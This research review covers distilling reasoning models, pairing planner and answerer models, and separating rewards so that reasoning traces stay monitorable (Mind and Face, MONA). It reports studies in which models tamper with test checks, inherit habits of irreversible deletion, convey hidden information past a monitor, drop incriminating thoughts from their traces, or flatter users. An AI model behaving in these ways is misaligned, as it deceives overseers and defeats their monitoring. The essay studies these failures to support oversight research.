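*R1dacted* (2025) shows how much the subject of the training data can matter. It tested the six smaller models DeepSeek distilled from R1 on 10,030 questions that R1 had censored, and they censored at most 0.3% of them. It then trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples mixed with censored answers about Taiwan. Thirty such answers were enough to make the model censor 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan. Its mathematics and science scores changed little, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the censorship.

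The low figure for DeepSeek's own students may understate their censorship. *R1dacted* counted refusals and stock pro-government replies, so it would miss answers that omit information without saying so. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) cites another study that found much more censorship in the distilled Qwen models. Qwen is also a Chinese model family, so some of that censorship may predate the distillation.

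### Starting a new model from an older one's traces

When a developer trains a new reasoning model on an older model's traces before starting reinforcement learning, the new model may copy habits that came from mistakes in the older one's training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* raised this concern in 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that rewards had accidentally depended on the reasoning trace in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. Such a reward can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of its traces. A later model trained on those traces may partly inherit the habit, even if its own training contains no such mistake.

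Redwood offers no experiment on this, and it doesn't think the accidents are the main reason Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's. But habits of reasoning do pass between models, including a weakness in recovering from distraction. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) found that after a Llama model trained on another model's traces, the two agreed more closely on which sentences in a trace mattered most. A filter would have trouble catching the habit Redwood describes, because the traces would reach correct answers and the fault would be in what they leave out. Successive models from one company may also share a base model, which would make subliminal transfer more likely. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), it is an open question whether traits survive several rounds of distillation.

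### What filters can catch

Filtering for correct answers removes little besides wrong answers. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) shows the same limitation in reinforcement learning. The researchers dropped every attempt that overwrote the tests without solving the problem, but kept attempts that overwrote the tests and also solved the problem. The model still learned to cheat in four of ten runs.

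Filtering traces by their visible content can work when the unwanted behaviour is easy to recognise. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model could either solve a number puzzle or tamper with the code that checked its answer. When the researchers removed every cheating trace before distillation, cheating stayed near zero throughout later reinforcement learning. The filter has to be thorough, because *Countdown-Code* also found that a model could learn to cheat when only 1% of the traces contained cheating.

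Even a strict content filter can fail to stop a student from inheriting unsafe behavior when it shares a base model with its teacher. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, gave a Llama model a habit of deleting things and had it plan 400 harmless tasks, such as listing files. They discarded every plan that matched any of 25 patterns for words like "delete" or "purge". Students trained on the remaining plans irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of test episodes, compared with 6.4% for the original model. Having a language model check each example did not prevent this either. In one run the filter removed 336 of the 400 plans, and discarding that many can leave a pattern across the remaining plans that is not visible in any single one.

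Neither kind of filter can catch a pattern that has no visible content, so what remains is to change the text or the training. Prasanna and colleagues compared several such changes, testing them on a love of an animal that had passed from Qwen to Llama. The table shows how often the student named the animal and how well it did at mathematics, both in percent.

| What the student trained on | Named the animal | Mathematics |
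|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 34 | 77 |
| Original answers, with the questions paraphrased | 22 | 78 |
| Answers paraphrased a few paragraphs at a time | 11 | 73 |
| Answers paraphrased whole | 5 | 53 |

Paraphrasing whole answers reduced accuracy far more here than in Roger's experiment, partly because the paraphrasing model shortened long solutions. Training on 1,000 examples 16 times, instead of 16,000 examples once, worked better than any of these methods. It cut the preference to 2% without hurting performance in mathematics, perhaps because the student memorised particular wordings instead of learning the pattern behind them. Telling the student during training that it loved the animal also worked, because the instruction already accounted for the preference and training then did less to build it into the student. But the instruction had to name the right animal, and a developer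 worried about an unknown trait would not know what to name.

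## Does a separate planner and answerer work better than one model doing both?

Splitting the job between two models can save a lot of money, and a small model trained for a specialised task can make a much stronger one more accurate. But when an expensive model plans for a cheaper one, the pair tends to score a little below the expensive model alone. Calling the same model twice, once to reason and once to answer, helps weak models more than strong ones. In one group's comparison, a single model trained for both jobs did better than two models trained separately.

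### A strong planner with a cheaper answerer

*Divide-or-Conquer?* (Wu et al., 2024) found that splitting a problem into sub-questions is easier to distil into a small model than solving it. A small student learned to split problems and could do so on new kinds of problem, while students trained to solve them lost accuracy and generalised poorly. Wu and colleagues' explanation was that solving takes a lot of subject knowledge, while splitting takes only general strategy. That would favour a small planner with a large answerer. Current coding tools often pair a large planner with a small answerer instead, because most steps in a long programming task are routine once the approach is chosen.

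Aider, an open-source programming assistant, added a two-model mode in September 2024. An "architect" model describes how to change the program, and an "editor" model turns the description into exact edits to the files. Early reasoning models often found the right solution but formatted the edits incorrectly, so the editor handles the formatting. In January 2025, Aider's developer reported that DeepSeek-R1 as architect with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as editor solved 64.0% of a set of programming problems, compared with 56.9% for R1 alone and 51.6% for Sonnet alone. Running the pair cost about $13. OpenAI's o1 alone scored 61.7% for about $187, and did not improve with Sonnet as its editor.

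Anthropic's *Advisor tool* describes a tool, released in April 2026, that lets a cheaper model get advice from a stronger one while working through a task. The cheaper model determines when to call the stronger one. Software then sends the stronger model everything so far, including the instructions, the results of each step and the text the cheaper model has just written. The stronger model reasons about this material and produces a plan or a correction, typically 400 to 700 tokens long. The software discards the reasoning trace, so the cheaper model receives only the advice.

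The table gives the main published results. The first two rows come from Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) and the last two from The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, which reports figures from Anthropic's developer team. Opus and Fable are Anthropic's larger models, Sonnet is mid-sized, and Haiku is the smallest. The SWE-bench tests measure how well a model fixes bugs in real software, and BrowseComp measures how well it finds hard-to-find facts on the web.

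| Pair | Test | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, advised by Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 2.7 points above Sonnet alone | 11.9% below Sonnet alone |
| Haiku 4.5, advised by Opus 4.6 | BrowseComp | 41.2%, against 19.7% for Haiku alone | 85% below Sonnet alone |
| Sonnet 5, advised by Fable 5 | SWE-bench Pro | 92% of Fable 5's score | 63% of Fable 5's |
| Fable 5, planning for several copies of Sonnet 5 | BrowseComp | 96% of Fable 5's score | 46% of Fable 5's |

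The Haiku result is the most convincing because the score more than doubled on 1,266 questions and both runs used the same settings. The first row is weaker evidence. According to the article's footnotes, Sonnet reasoned at length when it worked alone, but Anthropic turned this off and added a special prompt in the advised run. Either change could account for part of the saving.

In the last two rows, the pair does slightly worse than Fable 5 alone. How much this matters depends on how good Fable 5 is at the task. If Fable 5 solves 80 tasks out of 100, a pair with 92% of its score solves about 74, so failures rise from 20 to 26, or by nearly a third. The pair still costs about 32% less per solved task, since its relative cost of 0.63 divided by its relative score of 0.92 is 0.68. The pair is a good choice if failures are easy to spot and cheap to retry, and a poor one if each failure does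 lasting damage.

Anthropic advises against the tool for single questions, which leave nothing to plan, and for work in which every step needs the stronger model.

### What the split costs

Suppose a task needs a plan of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 4,000, and the strong model costs 10 units per token while the cheap one costs 1. The strong model alone costs

5,000 × 10 = 50,000 units

and the split costs

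1,000 × 10 + 4,000 × 1 = 14,000 units

Now suppose the strong model redoes every failed task from the beginning. If a fraction f of the split's answers fail, the average cost is 14,000 + 50,000 f. The split stays cheaper as long as

f < 1 − 14,000 ÷ 50,000 = 0.72

so it could fail on up to 72% of tasks and still save money. This leaves out three costs, and together they can remove most of the advantage.

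The first is the price of reading. Providers charge for the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes, and when the work is split, both models have to read the task. The price gap is often smaller than tenfold. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, and its *Claude Sonnet 5* lists $2 and $10, a fourfold difference. The next table applies these prices to the same plan and answer, first with nothing to read and then with 30,000 tokens of background, such as a program's existing code. In the second case, the cheap model also has to read the plan.

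| | Fable 5.2 alone | Split | Failures at which the saving disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | $0.20 | $0.08 | 60% |
| With 30,000 tokens to read | $0.44 | $0.38 | 13% |

With the reading included, the split saves only 13%, and a failure rate above 13% makes it more expensive. On long tasks the models read the same text many times, and providers lower the price of rereading by keeping the model's key-value cache. But Martin (2026) points out in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* that this cache works for only one model, so a second model has to process the whole text again at full price. The split therefore works best when the answerer writes a lot and the planner rarely reads and doesn't read much at a time.

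Finding the failures also costs money. The 72% figure assumes that something picks them out for free. A program's tests can do that, but for a research report a person or a strong model would have to check each answer. If each check costs c units, the limit falls to

f < 1 − (14,000 + c) ÷ 50,000

For example, a check that uses 10,000 units lowers it to 52%. In teaching slides from UT Austin, the recommended measure is the total for everything, including human review and rework, divided by the number of results that pass.

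The third drawback of using two models is that the developer gives up the alternative, which is often to run one strong model at a lower "effort" setting, where it reasons less and takes fewer steps. Martin reports that Fable 5.1 at low effort matched Fable 5 at high effort on a programming test for a third of the cost. Part of that saving came from Fable 5.1's lower price for reading, but at Fable 5's prices the saving would still have been about 40%. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* recommends starting with the most capable model and adjusting its effort, because such models often finish a task in fewer steps. The published figures for Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 don't include Fable 5 at a lower effort, so they can't show whether the second model was worth adding.

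### A small adviser for a model nobody can retrain

A company that uses GPT-5 or Gemini over the internet can't change that model's weights, but it can train its own small model to write advice for the larger one. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls these small models Advisor Models. The advice replaces the trace in the hand-over formula, and only the first factor, which belongs to the adviser, can change. During training, the adviser writes several pieces of advice for a question, the answerer responds to each, and software scores the answers. Reinforcement learning then uses those scores as the adviser's reward. The adviser doesn't have to solve the problem itself, and nobody has to write examples of good advice.

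The researchers used cheap answerers during training, because 200 examples would have taken 32,000 calls to the answerer. They then gave the trained adviser to a stronger model that had not been used in training. Most of the advisers were small Qwen models. The three tasks were calculating a person's tax from the official instructions, fixing faults in software, and translating from Kalamang, a language with very little written material. Tax is scored by the percentage correct, software by the average number of steps (lower is better), and translation by overlap with a reference translation.

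| | Tax | Translation | Software steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap answerer alone | 64.8 | 33.1 | 19.1 |
| With an untrained adviser | 52.0 | 33.2 | 13.7 |
| With the trained adviser | 76.8 | 45.8 | 14.4 |
| Stronger answerer alone | 67.2 | 46.2 | 31.7 |
| With the same trained adviser | 85.6 | 47.8 | 26.3 |

The cheap answerers were GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the stronger ones were GPT-5.2, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

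Advice from an untrained adviser made results worse in the tax and software tasks. In the tax task, accuracy fell by almost 13 points, even though the answerer made an attempt before seeing any advice, which should have limited the damage. In the software task, the untrained adviser reduced the number of steps, but the share of faults fixed fell from 61.2% to 52.6%. After the adviser was trained, the share returned to 61.2% and most of the reduction in steps remained. Among other things, the adviser had learned to suggest searching for the relevant text instead of listing the contents of folders.

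GPT-5.2's 18-point improvement on tax comes from a test set of only 25 people's returns, so it amounts to about five of them. Gemini 3 Pro took 17% fewer steps, not the 24.6% given in the paper's abstract, which is the figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A reward for the whole task doesn't show which piece of advice changed the result. AdviSD, a method that Google researchers published in September 2026, is meant to identify that advice. In *ADVISD*, Agrawal, Cui and colleagues (2026) give the example of an answerer that searches for flights reliably but sometimes guesses the passenger's identification number when it books. After a failed booking, a model reviewing the attempt may suggest looking up the passenger first and searching for flights more carefully. Both suggestions are sensible, but only the first would have changed the result. Training on the second can make the adviser worse elsewhere,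 because all its training adjusts the same weights.

AdviSD therefore estimates how much each piece of advice mattered. The adviser takes the answerer's recorded response, with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, and computes how probable it would have found each token with the advice and without it:

c = average over t of [log p(yₜ | with advice, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log p(yₜ | without advice, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]

If the advice to look up the passenger raised a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.8, that token would add log 8 = 2.08 to the sum. Advice about the flight search that raised a probability from 0.90 to 0.92 would add only 0.02. AdviSD keeps a correction if c is further from zero than it is for 95% of advice borrowed from unrelated tasks. It also keeps corrections for moments when the adviser should have given advice but didn't. A copy of the adviser that is given the feedback then acts as the adviser's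 teacher.

The formula uses the adviser's own probabilities because the answerer's are private. So c measures how much the advice changed the adviser's predictions, which may differ from its effect on the answerer. The results suggest that the two effects are close enough for c to be useful. The table gives accuracy, in percent, on 320 tasks that involve using software tools over several turns.

| Adviser | Gemini 3.7 Flash answering | Claude Sonnet 4.6 answering |
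|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 56.1 | 54.2 |
| The answerer's own model | 59.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on rewards alone | 61.4 | 58.9 |
| The same, plus randomly chosen corrections | 62.9 | 60.6 |
| The same, plus corrections chosen by AdviSD | 67.8 | 63.1 |

The random corrections are an important control because training on fewer corrections might have helped regardless of which ones were kept. The corrections AdviSD chose beat random ones by 4.9 and 2.5 points. Without retraining, the advisers also raised the average score on four other sets of tasks, by 2.7 points for Gemini and 3.6 for Claude. An adviser trained for one company's model also helped the other company's model, though less than an adviser trained for that model did.

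*Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, October 2026) describes a method called HSAD that replaces reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. First, a strong model studies the answerer's failures and groups them into a fixed list of mistakes and remedies. The answerer then attempts every training question under each of several strategies, which shows directly which one works best. A teacher that can see the correct answer and all the attempts writes the advice that would have helped most, and a small adviser learns to write that advice from the question alone. When no strategy does better than the usual one, the adviser learns to recommend no change.

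In one of the paper's examples, a financial research program is asked for a company's revenue by product in dollars, but the company publishes only percentages. The program may fill in its own estimates. Useful advice is to report the percentages and explain that the dollar figures are not public.

On 220 financial research questions, an adviser model with 8 billion weights raised the score of Samaya AI's research program from 52.9% to 56.6%. The program's own high-effort setting scored about the same, 56.0%, but the advised version cost 37% less per question. Koyluoglu works for Samaya AI.

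A much weaker answerer, Qwen3-4B, gained far more on a simulated shopping task, where its share of fully successful purchases rose from 3.8% to 23.2%. Much of the advice simply copied details from the customer's request, such as size and colour, into a list of buttons to click. A stronger model would probably have picked up those details unaided.

### One model called twice

A developer can also split the job without a second model. Ko, Seo and Kim (2025), in *Cooperative Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Question Answering*, built a system that looks up documents before it answers. In one of their examples, the question is which of two films had the director who died later. The model first breaks this into smaller questions and writes a chain of facts, leaving gaps where it is unsure:

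> *45 Calibre Echo* was directed by Bruce M. Mitchell. Mitchell died on (uncertain).

A search program finds relevant documents, and the model uses them to fill the gaps and then answer. The researchers compared filling the gaps and answering in one call with doing them in two. The table gives results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from more than one document. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer, and F1 gives partial credit for shared words.

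| Model | Exact match: one call | Two calls | F1: one call | Two calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 58.7 | 64.2 | 72.7 | 77.8 |
| Gemma2-27B | 59.9 | 64.9 | 75.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.1 | 64.7 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| o3 | 70.2 | 71.1 | 83.3 | 82.8 |

The two Gemma models gained about five points of exact match from the second call, GPT-4o-mini gained less than two, and o3 gained less than one. The paper says separate calls were better for every model, but o3's F1 score fell slightly. With 1,000 questions, differences of about a point could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o-mini's gain is based on a two-call exact match score of 64.7, but the paper gives that score as 65.6 elsewhere.

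Ko and colleagues think that small models struggle to do two demanding things in a single response. If so, the split compensates for a weakness, and a model without that weakness has little to gain. o3 is the only reasoning model in this comparison, so its trace may already provide what the extra call would.

AdviSD tested a similar case, in which another copy of the answerer gave the advice. This raised Claude's score on the main test by 5.5 points and Gemini's by 1.4. On the four other sets of tasks, Claude's average rose by only 0.4 points and Gemini's fell by 0.4, so a second copy of the same model did not reliably help.

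### Does the benefit shrink as models improve?

The benefit of a separate planner seems to shrink when the planner supplies something that better models can do for themselves. The translation adviser raised GPT-4o mini's score by 12.7 points but GPT-5's by only 1.6, because GPT-5 already had most of the knowledge the adviser supplied and scored close to a human expert. Anthropic likewise says that its adviser tool helps less as the answerer approaches the adviser in ability. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) makes the general point that the software around a model is built on assumptions about what the model can't do, and that those assumptions go out of date.

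In the tax results, by contrast, the stronger model gained more from the adviser, which raised GPT-5.2's score by 18.4 points and GPT-4.1 mini's by 12.0. With 25 test cases, this difference could be due to chance. But a stronger model may also be better at using good advice, much as receiving models in hand-over experiments gain more from a trace when they can finish the remaining steps themselves.

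Some advice should stay useful however good the answerer becomes, because it contains information the answerer has no other way to get. Asawa and colleagues tested this with made-up users whose preferences didn't appear in the question. An adviser could learn these preferences from the scores during training, and with its help GPT-5's outputs earned 85% to 100% of the available reward, compared with 40% to 60% with a single fixed prompt. A company's unwritten rules for reporting a figure are another example of such information. In these cases the adviser supplies local knowledge more than it plans, and a longer prompt might work as well if somebody could write that knowledge down.

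The split can also save money, depending on prices. As long as a strong model costs several times as much as one that can handle the routine steps, the split will be cheaper for some tasks. As the cheap model improves, it fails less often, which makes the split more attractive until the cheap model can do the whole task alone.

### What goes wrong between planner and answerer

In these systems, the planner passes only a short text to the answerer. Suppose a planner rejects sorting a company's records by date because some dates are missing, and recommends sorting by invoice number instead. If it leaves out the reason, an answerer that finds a damaged invoice number may switch to dates, which the planner had ruled out. A single model doing both jobs would still have the rejected option in its trace.

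Longer advice might prevent some of these mistakes, but it costs more. Anthropic limited the adviser to 2,048 tokens per call, including its reasoning, on a set of hard problems. The adviser's output fell to about a seventh of its usual length with no detectable loss of quality. However, each setting had only 40 trials, too few to reveal a loss of several points.

A plan can also go out of date once work begins, because the planner wrote it before anyone knew what the files contained or which tests would fail. To fix this, the planner in *PilotRL* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews the plan after every action, keeps the steps already taken and rewrites the rest. Frequent replanning is expensive if the planner is the more expensive model. In the earlier example, each new 1,000-token plan costs 10,000 units, so with five plans the split costs 54,000 units, more than using the strong model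 alone.

Anthropic suggests that the answerer consult the adviser two or three times per programming task: after first looking at the files, before declaring the work finished, and again if it gets stuck. Prompting Haiku 4.5 to consult the adviser at its second turn, if it hadn't already, raised the share of tasks it passed by about 7 percentage points. But on tasks where the answerer would normally have waited until the seventh turn or later, the same reminder was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points. An adviser consulted too early has little information to work with, and the early consultation can replace a better-timed one.

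The answerer may also find evidence that contradicts the plan. Under Anthropic's suggested instructions, it should take the advice seriously but adapt when a step fails or a file shows that a specific claim is wrong. If its findings conflict with the advice, it should describe the conflict and consult the adviser once more before choosing. The answerer can't send the adviser a separate message, so it has to write its question into the conversation that the adviser will read. Consulting again can expose a mistaken plan, but only if the answerer notices the conflict. It may not, since receivers in the hand-over experiments often followed corrupted reasoning on questions they could answer correctly by themselves.

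When the final answer is wrong, it can be hard to tell which model caused the error. The plan may have been bad, the answerer may not have followed a good plan, or the plan may have been sound but too hard for this answerer to carry out. Developers need to know which happened because each problem has a different fix. HSAD gives the clearest evidence by running the same answerer under every strategy, but the number of runs grows with the number of strategies. AdviSD's estimate needs no extra runs, but it depends on the adviser predicting the answerer's behaviour reasonably well. With a single model, developers don't have to work out which model caused the error, but they still have to find which step went wrong.

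### Training one model for both jobs

A planner that wasn't trained with a particular answerer may write plans that the answerer can't carry out. Training the two jobs together is meant to prevent this. Lu and colleagues trained one set of weights to act as planner and answerer in turn, on tasks such as simulated household errands, crafting items in a game and guessing words.

PilotRL trains one model in three stages. The model first learns to follow plans written by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, and then learns to write good plans itself. In the last stage, it earns rewards only for using the right format and completing the whole task efficiently. For comparison, the researchers trained two separate copies of the same starting model, one to follow plans and one to write them. The table gives average scores on six sets of tasks.

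| Starting model | One model for both jobs | Separate planner and answerer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct | 70.4 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.8 | 67.1 |

The single model scored higher in every comparison, by 2.7 to 4.9 points, with half as many weights in total. It still scored higher on the two sets of tasks that were not part of the training.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using one model instead of two, because their training also differed. The separate models went through only the first two kinds of training, so they never practised working together. The single model did practise both roles together, which may explain the difference. During the last stage, the quality of its plans dipped before rising again, which Lu and colleagues think happened because the planner was adjusting to what the answerer could do. Two separate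 models could go through the same stage, but Lu and colleagues did not test this. DeepSeek-V3 also simulated the tasks during training, awarded many of the training rewards and judged the final results, so a model that learned to produce what DeepSeek-V3 rates highly would have scored well partly for that reason.

Even without any training, prompting each model to write a plan and keep revising it raised average scores by 7.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 5.7 for LLaMA3.1-8B and 3.6 for Qwen3-8B, compared with deciding one step at a time. The same model did the planning and the answering here, so the gain came from the plan and not from a second model. The gain was smallest for Qwen3-8B, the only one of the three built as a reasoning model, which probably does some of this planning unprompted.

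## Does separating the reasoner from the answerer make a capable system easier to oversee?

Separating the reasoner from the answerer can make a system easier to oversee, but only if the developer also separates their rewards. A reasoner rewarded when people like the final answer will learn to write traces that lead to such answers, even if another model writes the answers. In a Google DeepMind experiment, separate rewards stopped a model from passing on information it was supposed to leave out, even though the same model did both the reasoning and the answering.

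### Mind and Face

Developers train models to be polite and inoffensive as well as correct. In an ordinary reasoning model, the same weights produce the trace and the answer, so training the answers to sound acceptable can also make the traces reveal less. Anyone monitoring the traces would then find fewer signs of trouble, even if the model's behaviour had not improved.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has warned since 2023 that a model trained not to write bad thoughts may learn to disguise them. He proposes dividing the work between two models. He first called the design Shoggoth and Face, after the shapeless monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, and later Mind and Face. The Mind, the developer's best model, reasons at length and reaches a conclusion. The Face reads the reasoning trace and the conclusion, then writes what the user sees. Only the Face is trained for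 tone and manners. A third model could summarise the trace for users and leave out anything dangerous or private.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan. The Mind might write that the plan will lose money and that the user clearly wants praise. The Face can then break the news kindly. If it praises the plan instead, anyone who has both texts can see the contradiction. If a single model did both jobs and was trained on users' ratings, the training might remove the unflattering judgement from its reasoning trace as well as its answer.

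The design can also include a paraphraser between the two models, to break any code in the Mind's wording that could pass hidden information to the Face. For example, "one pen costs 75p" might become "the price per pen is 75p". Roger found little sign of such codes in one Claude model. Using a paraphraser throughout training would also remove the reward for developing such a code.

In 2022, before there were reasoning models, Tamera Lanham proposed having language models think out loud and using the text for oversight. Researchers would need tests of whether the written reasoning produces the answer, and models that pass those tests. Software could then block answers that came from reasoning people disapproved of, or developers could train the model to reason acceptably. Lanham warned that this training might teach the model to obscure its reasoning. Mind and Face avoids this risk by moving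 the training for acceptability to another model. But it still needs Lanham's tests, because written reasoning can be unfaithful even without that training.

Kokotajlo also co-wrote a paper with Bengio, Bloom and colleagues (2025) that calls written reasoning a unique but imperfect opportunity to look for an intent to misbehave.

### Why separate weights are not enough

Suppose the system earns a reward R(a) for its answer. With p₁ for the reasoner and p₂ for the answerer, the average reward on a question is

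J = Σᵣ Σₐ p₁(r | q) p₂(a | q, r) R(a)

Reinforcement learning moves the reasoner's weights in the direction that raises J fastest, written ∇J. Only p₁ depends on those weights, and ∇p₁ = p₁ ∇log p₁, so

∇J = E[R(a) ∇log p₁(r | q)]

where E means the average over traces and answers sampled from the two models. This is the standard policy gradient. It makes a trace more probable when the answer that followed it earned a high reward. The update changes only the reasoner, but it depends on the reward for the answerer's text. If R(a) includes a penalty for rude answers, the reasoner learns to avoid traces that tend to produce them.

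A single model has one set of weights for both jobs, and its update is

∇J = E[R(a) (∇log p(r | q) + ∇log p(a | q, r))]

Pressure on the answers can therefore reach the trace in two ways. The first term rewards a trace for the answer that follows it. The second term changes how the model writes answers, which may also change how it writes traces. Using separate models for reasoning and answering prevents this second effect on traces, but the first term still rewards them for the answers that follow.

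In an example with invented numbers, the reasoner writes a frank trace half the time and a guarded one the other half. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, with 1 subtracted if the answer sounds unacceptable.

| | Frank trace | Guarded trace |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 90% | 80% |
| Answer sounds unacceptable | 40% | 10% |
| Average reward | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Training will favour the guarded trace, although it leads to more wrong answers. If the reasoner were rewarded only for correctness, training would favour the frank trace, which would score 0.9 to the guarded trace's 0.8.

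If the answerer learned to phrase things well whatever it read, so that only 5% of answers sounded unacceptable after either trace, the frank trace would earn 0.85 and the guarded one 0.75, and even a shared reward would favour frankness. A good answerer therefore removes much of the pressure on the reasoner to be guarded. But if the two models train together, the reasoner may become guarded before the answerer is good enough.

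The more dependable remedy is to reward the reasoner for correctness alone and the answerer for presentation. Write C for the correctness of the reasoner's conclusion and P for how well the answer is presented. The two updates are

reasoner: E[C ∇log p₁(r | q)]

answerer: E[P ∇log p₂(a | q, r)]

P has to include a penalty for misreporting the conclusion, or the answerer could earn its reward by stating pleasant falsehoods. Software should also score the reasoner's own written conclusion. If it scored the answerer's version, the reasoner would lose reward whenever the answerer softened or withheld a correct conclusion, and training would again push the reasoner to write traces that suit the answerer.

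Some existing methods already train the trace and the answer through separate terms. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) rewards a trace according to how probable it makes the known correct answer a*. Its update is

E[p(a* | q, r) (∇log p(r | q) + ∇log p(a* | q, r))]

The first term trains the trace and the second trains the answer. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) also separates the two. Both methods apply the terms to one set of weights, but a developer could apply each term to a separate model.

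These methods need a known correct answer, which is available in mathematics but usually not for advice on a business plan. A person or another model has to judge whether the advice is correct, and good presentation may influence that judgement. Correctness alone is therefore hardest to reward on the questions where tone matters most. Even a reward based only on correctness has limits, as the title of *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) indicates.

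Developers can also reward traces by mistake. Redwood Research criticised Anthropic for doing this and praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding it, but OpenAI has also reported grading traces by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judges that OpenAI's traces would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage. The greater worry is that a model might stop mentioning the goals behind its actions. Using two models should make these accidents less likely, because a grader that receives only the Face's text can't score the Mind's.

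### Separate rewards in practice

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) compared shared and separate rewards on invented loan applications. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model rewrote each application as a summary that left out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from that summary alone. Another copy of Gemini monitored the summaries and penalised any that mentioned nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A summary that conveyed nationality would therefore lead to better decisions.

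Write s for the summary, d for the decision, M(s) for the monitor's score and C(d) for the correctness of the decision. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the summary with both rewards:

E[(M(s) + C(d)) ∇log p(s | application)]

MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains it with the first alone:

E[M(s) ∇log p(s | application)]

Under ordinary training, the decisions became more accurate than was possible without using nationality, yet the monitor rarely flagged a problem. The summaries had come to describe similar finances more or less favourably depending on the applicant's nationality. Farquhar notes in *Optimization around Control* that even a person would find this hard to spot without comparing two summaries side by side. To confirm the cause, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, and the model did far worse. With separate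 rewards, the model scored about as well as was possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

A paraphraser might not have helped here. The information lay in which facts the summary stressed, and a good paraphrase would keep the emphasis.

In another experiment, a fixed copy of the model made the decisions, and the summaries were rewarded for how those decisions turned out. The summaries began to convey nationality again. This is strong evidence for the policy-gradient argument, because the summaries adapted to the deciding model even though it was separate and never changed.

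In Mind and Face, a Mind built from an ordinary chat model might start with guarded habits, and freedom from further pressure wouldn't necessarily remove them. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so that the summaries earned reward for mentioning nationality. The model still left nationality out and conveyed it indirectly. The researchers think this was because the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began.

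In the loan experiment, separate rewards lowered accuracy by up to 30 points, a loss the designers wanted. In general, losing performance is harder to accept. This training ignores what happens after each step, so somebody has to judge in advance whether the step will be useful, and the model learns only strategies that look good to that judge. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder at first but turned out to be brilliant, and MONA would have had great difficulty finding it. They considered the method unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first.

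Separate rewards sometimes only appear to make a model perform worse. In another of their experiments, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy, so it scored well but wrote bad programs. With separate rewards, it scored lower on its own tests but better on independent ones.

Mind and Face rewards the Mind for a correct outcome but not for looking acceptable. The loan experiment does the reverse with its first text. In both designs, no text is rewarded for both, so training doesn't encourage the model to make a useful but unwelcome thought look harmless. The Mind can still find a brilliant move that nobody foresaw. It can also settle on a bad strategy, and then the design helps only if somebody reads the trace and acts on it.

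Farquhar doubts that companies could tolerate such traces. He predicts that they would struggle, politically and perhaps with regulators, to release a system after their own monitor had repeatedly flagged bad behaviour, and that they would be tempted to train the system to stop producing the offending text.

### When the answer ignores the reasoning

A single model can give answers that don't follow from its reasoning, even if nobody intended this. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, turned GSM8K's word problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models on them by reinforcement learning. The correct option was always A for one group of models and varied in position for the other. The reward depended on the chosen letter and the layout, not on the quality of the reasoning.

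The researchers then tested both groups on 135 new questions with the correct option in varying positions. After training in which A was always right, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% of the questions right, no better than guessing. When the correct option varied in training, it got about 67% right. The reasoning was often still sound. In one example, a model correctly worked out that one juice box cost 2 dollars more than another, but answered A instead of D.

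The table shows the percentage of all questions on which the reasoning reached the correct answer but the model chose a wrong option. The researchers measured this by comparing the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer, and by asking GPT-4.1-mini to judge.

| Model | Number check: varied training | Always A | Judge: varied training | Always A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2 | 28.6 | 11.4 | 42.7 |
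| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0 | 19.3 | 5.7 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5 | 15.6 | 2.2 | 29.1 |

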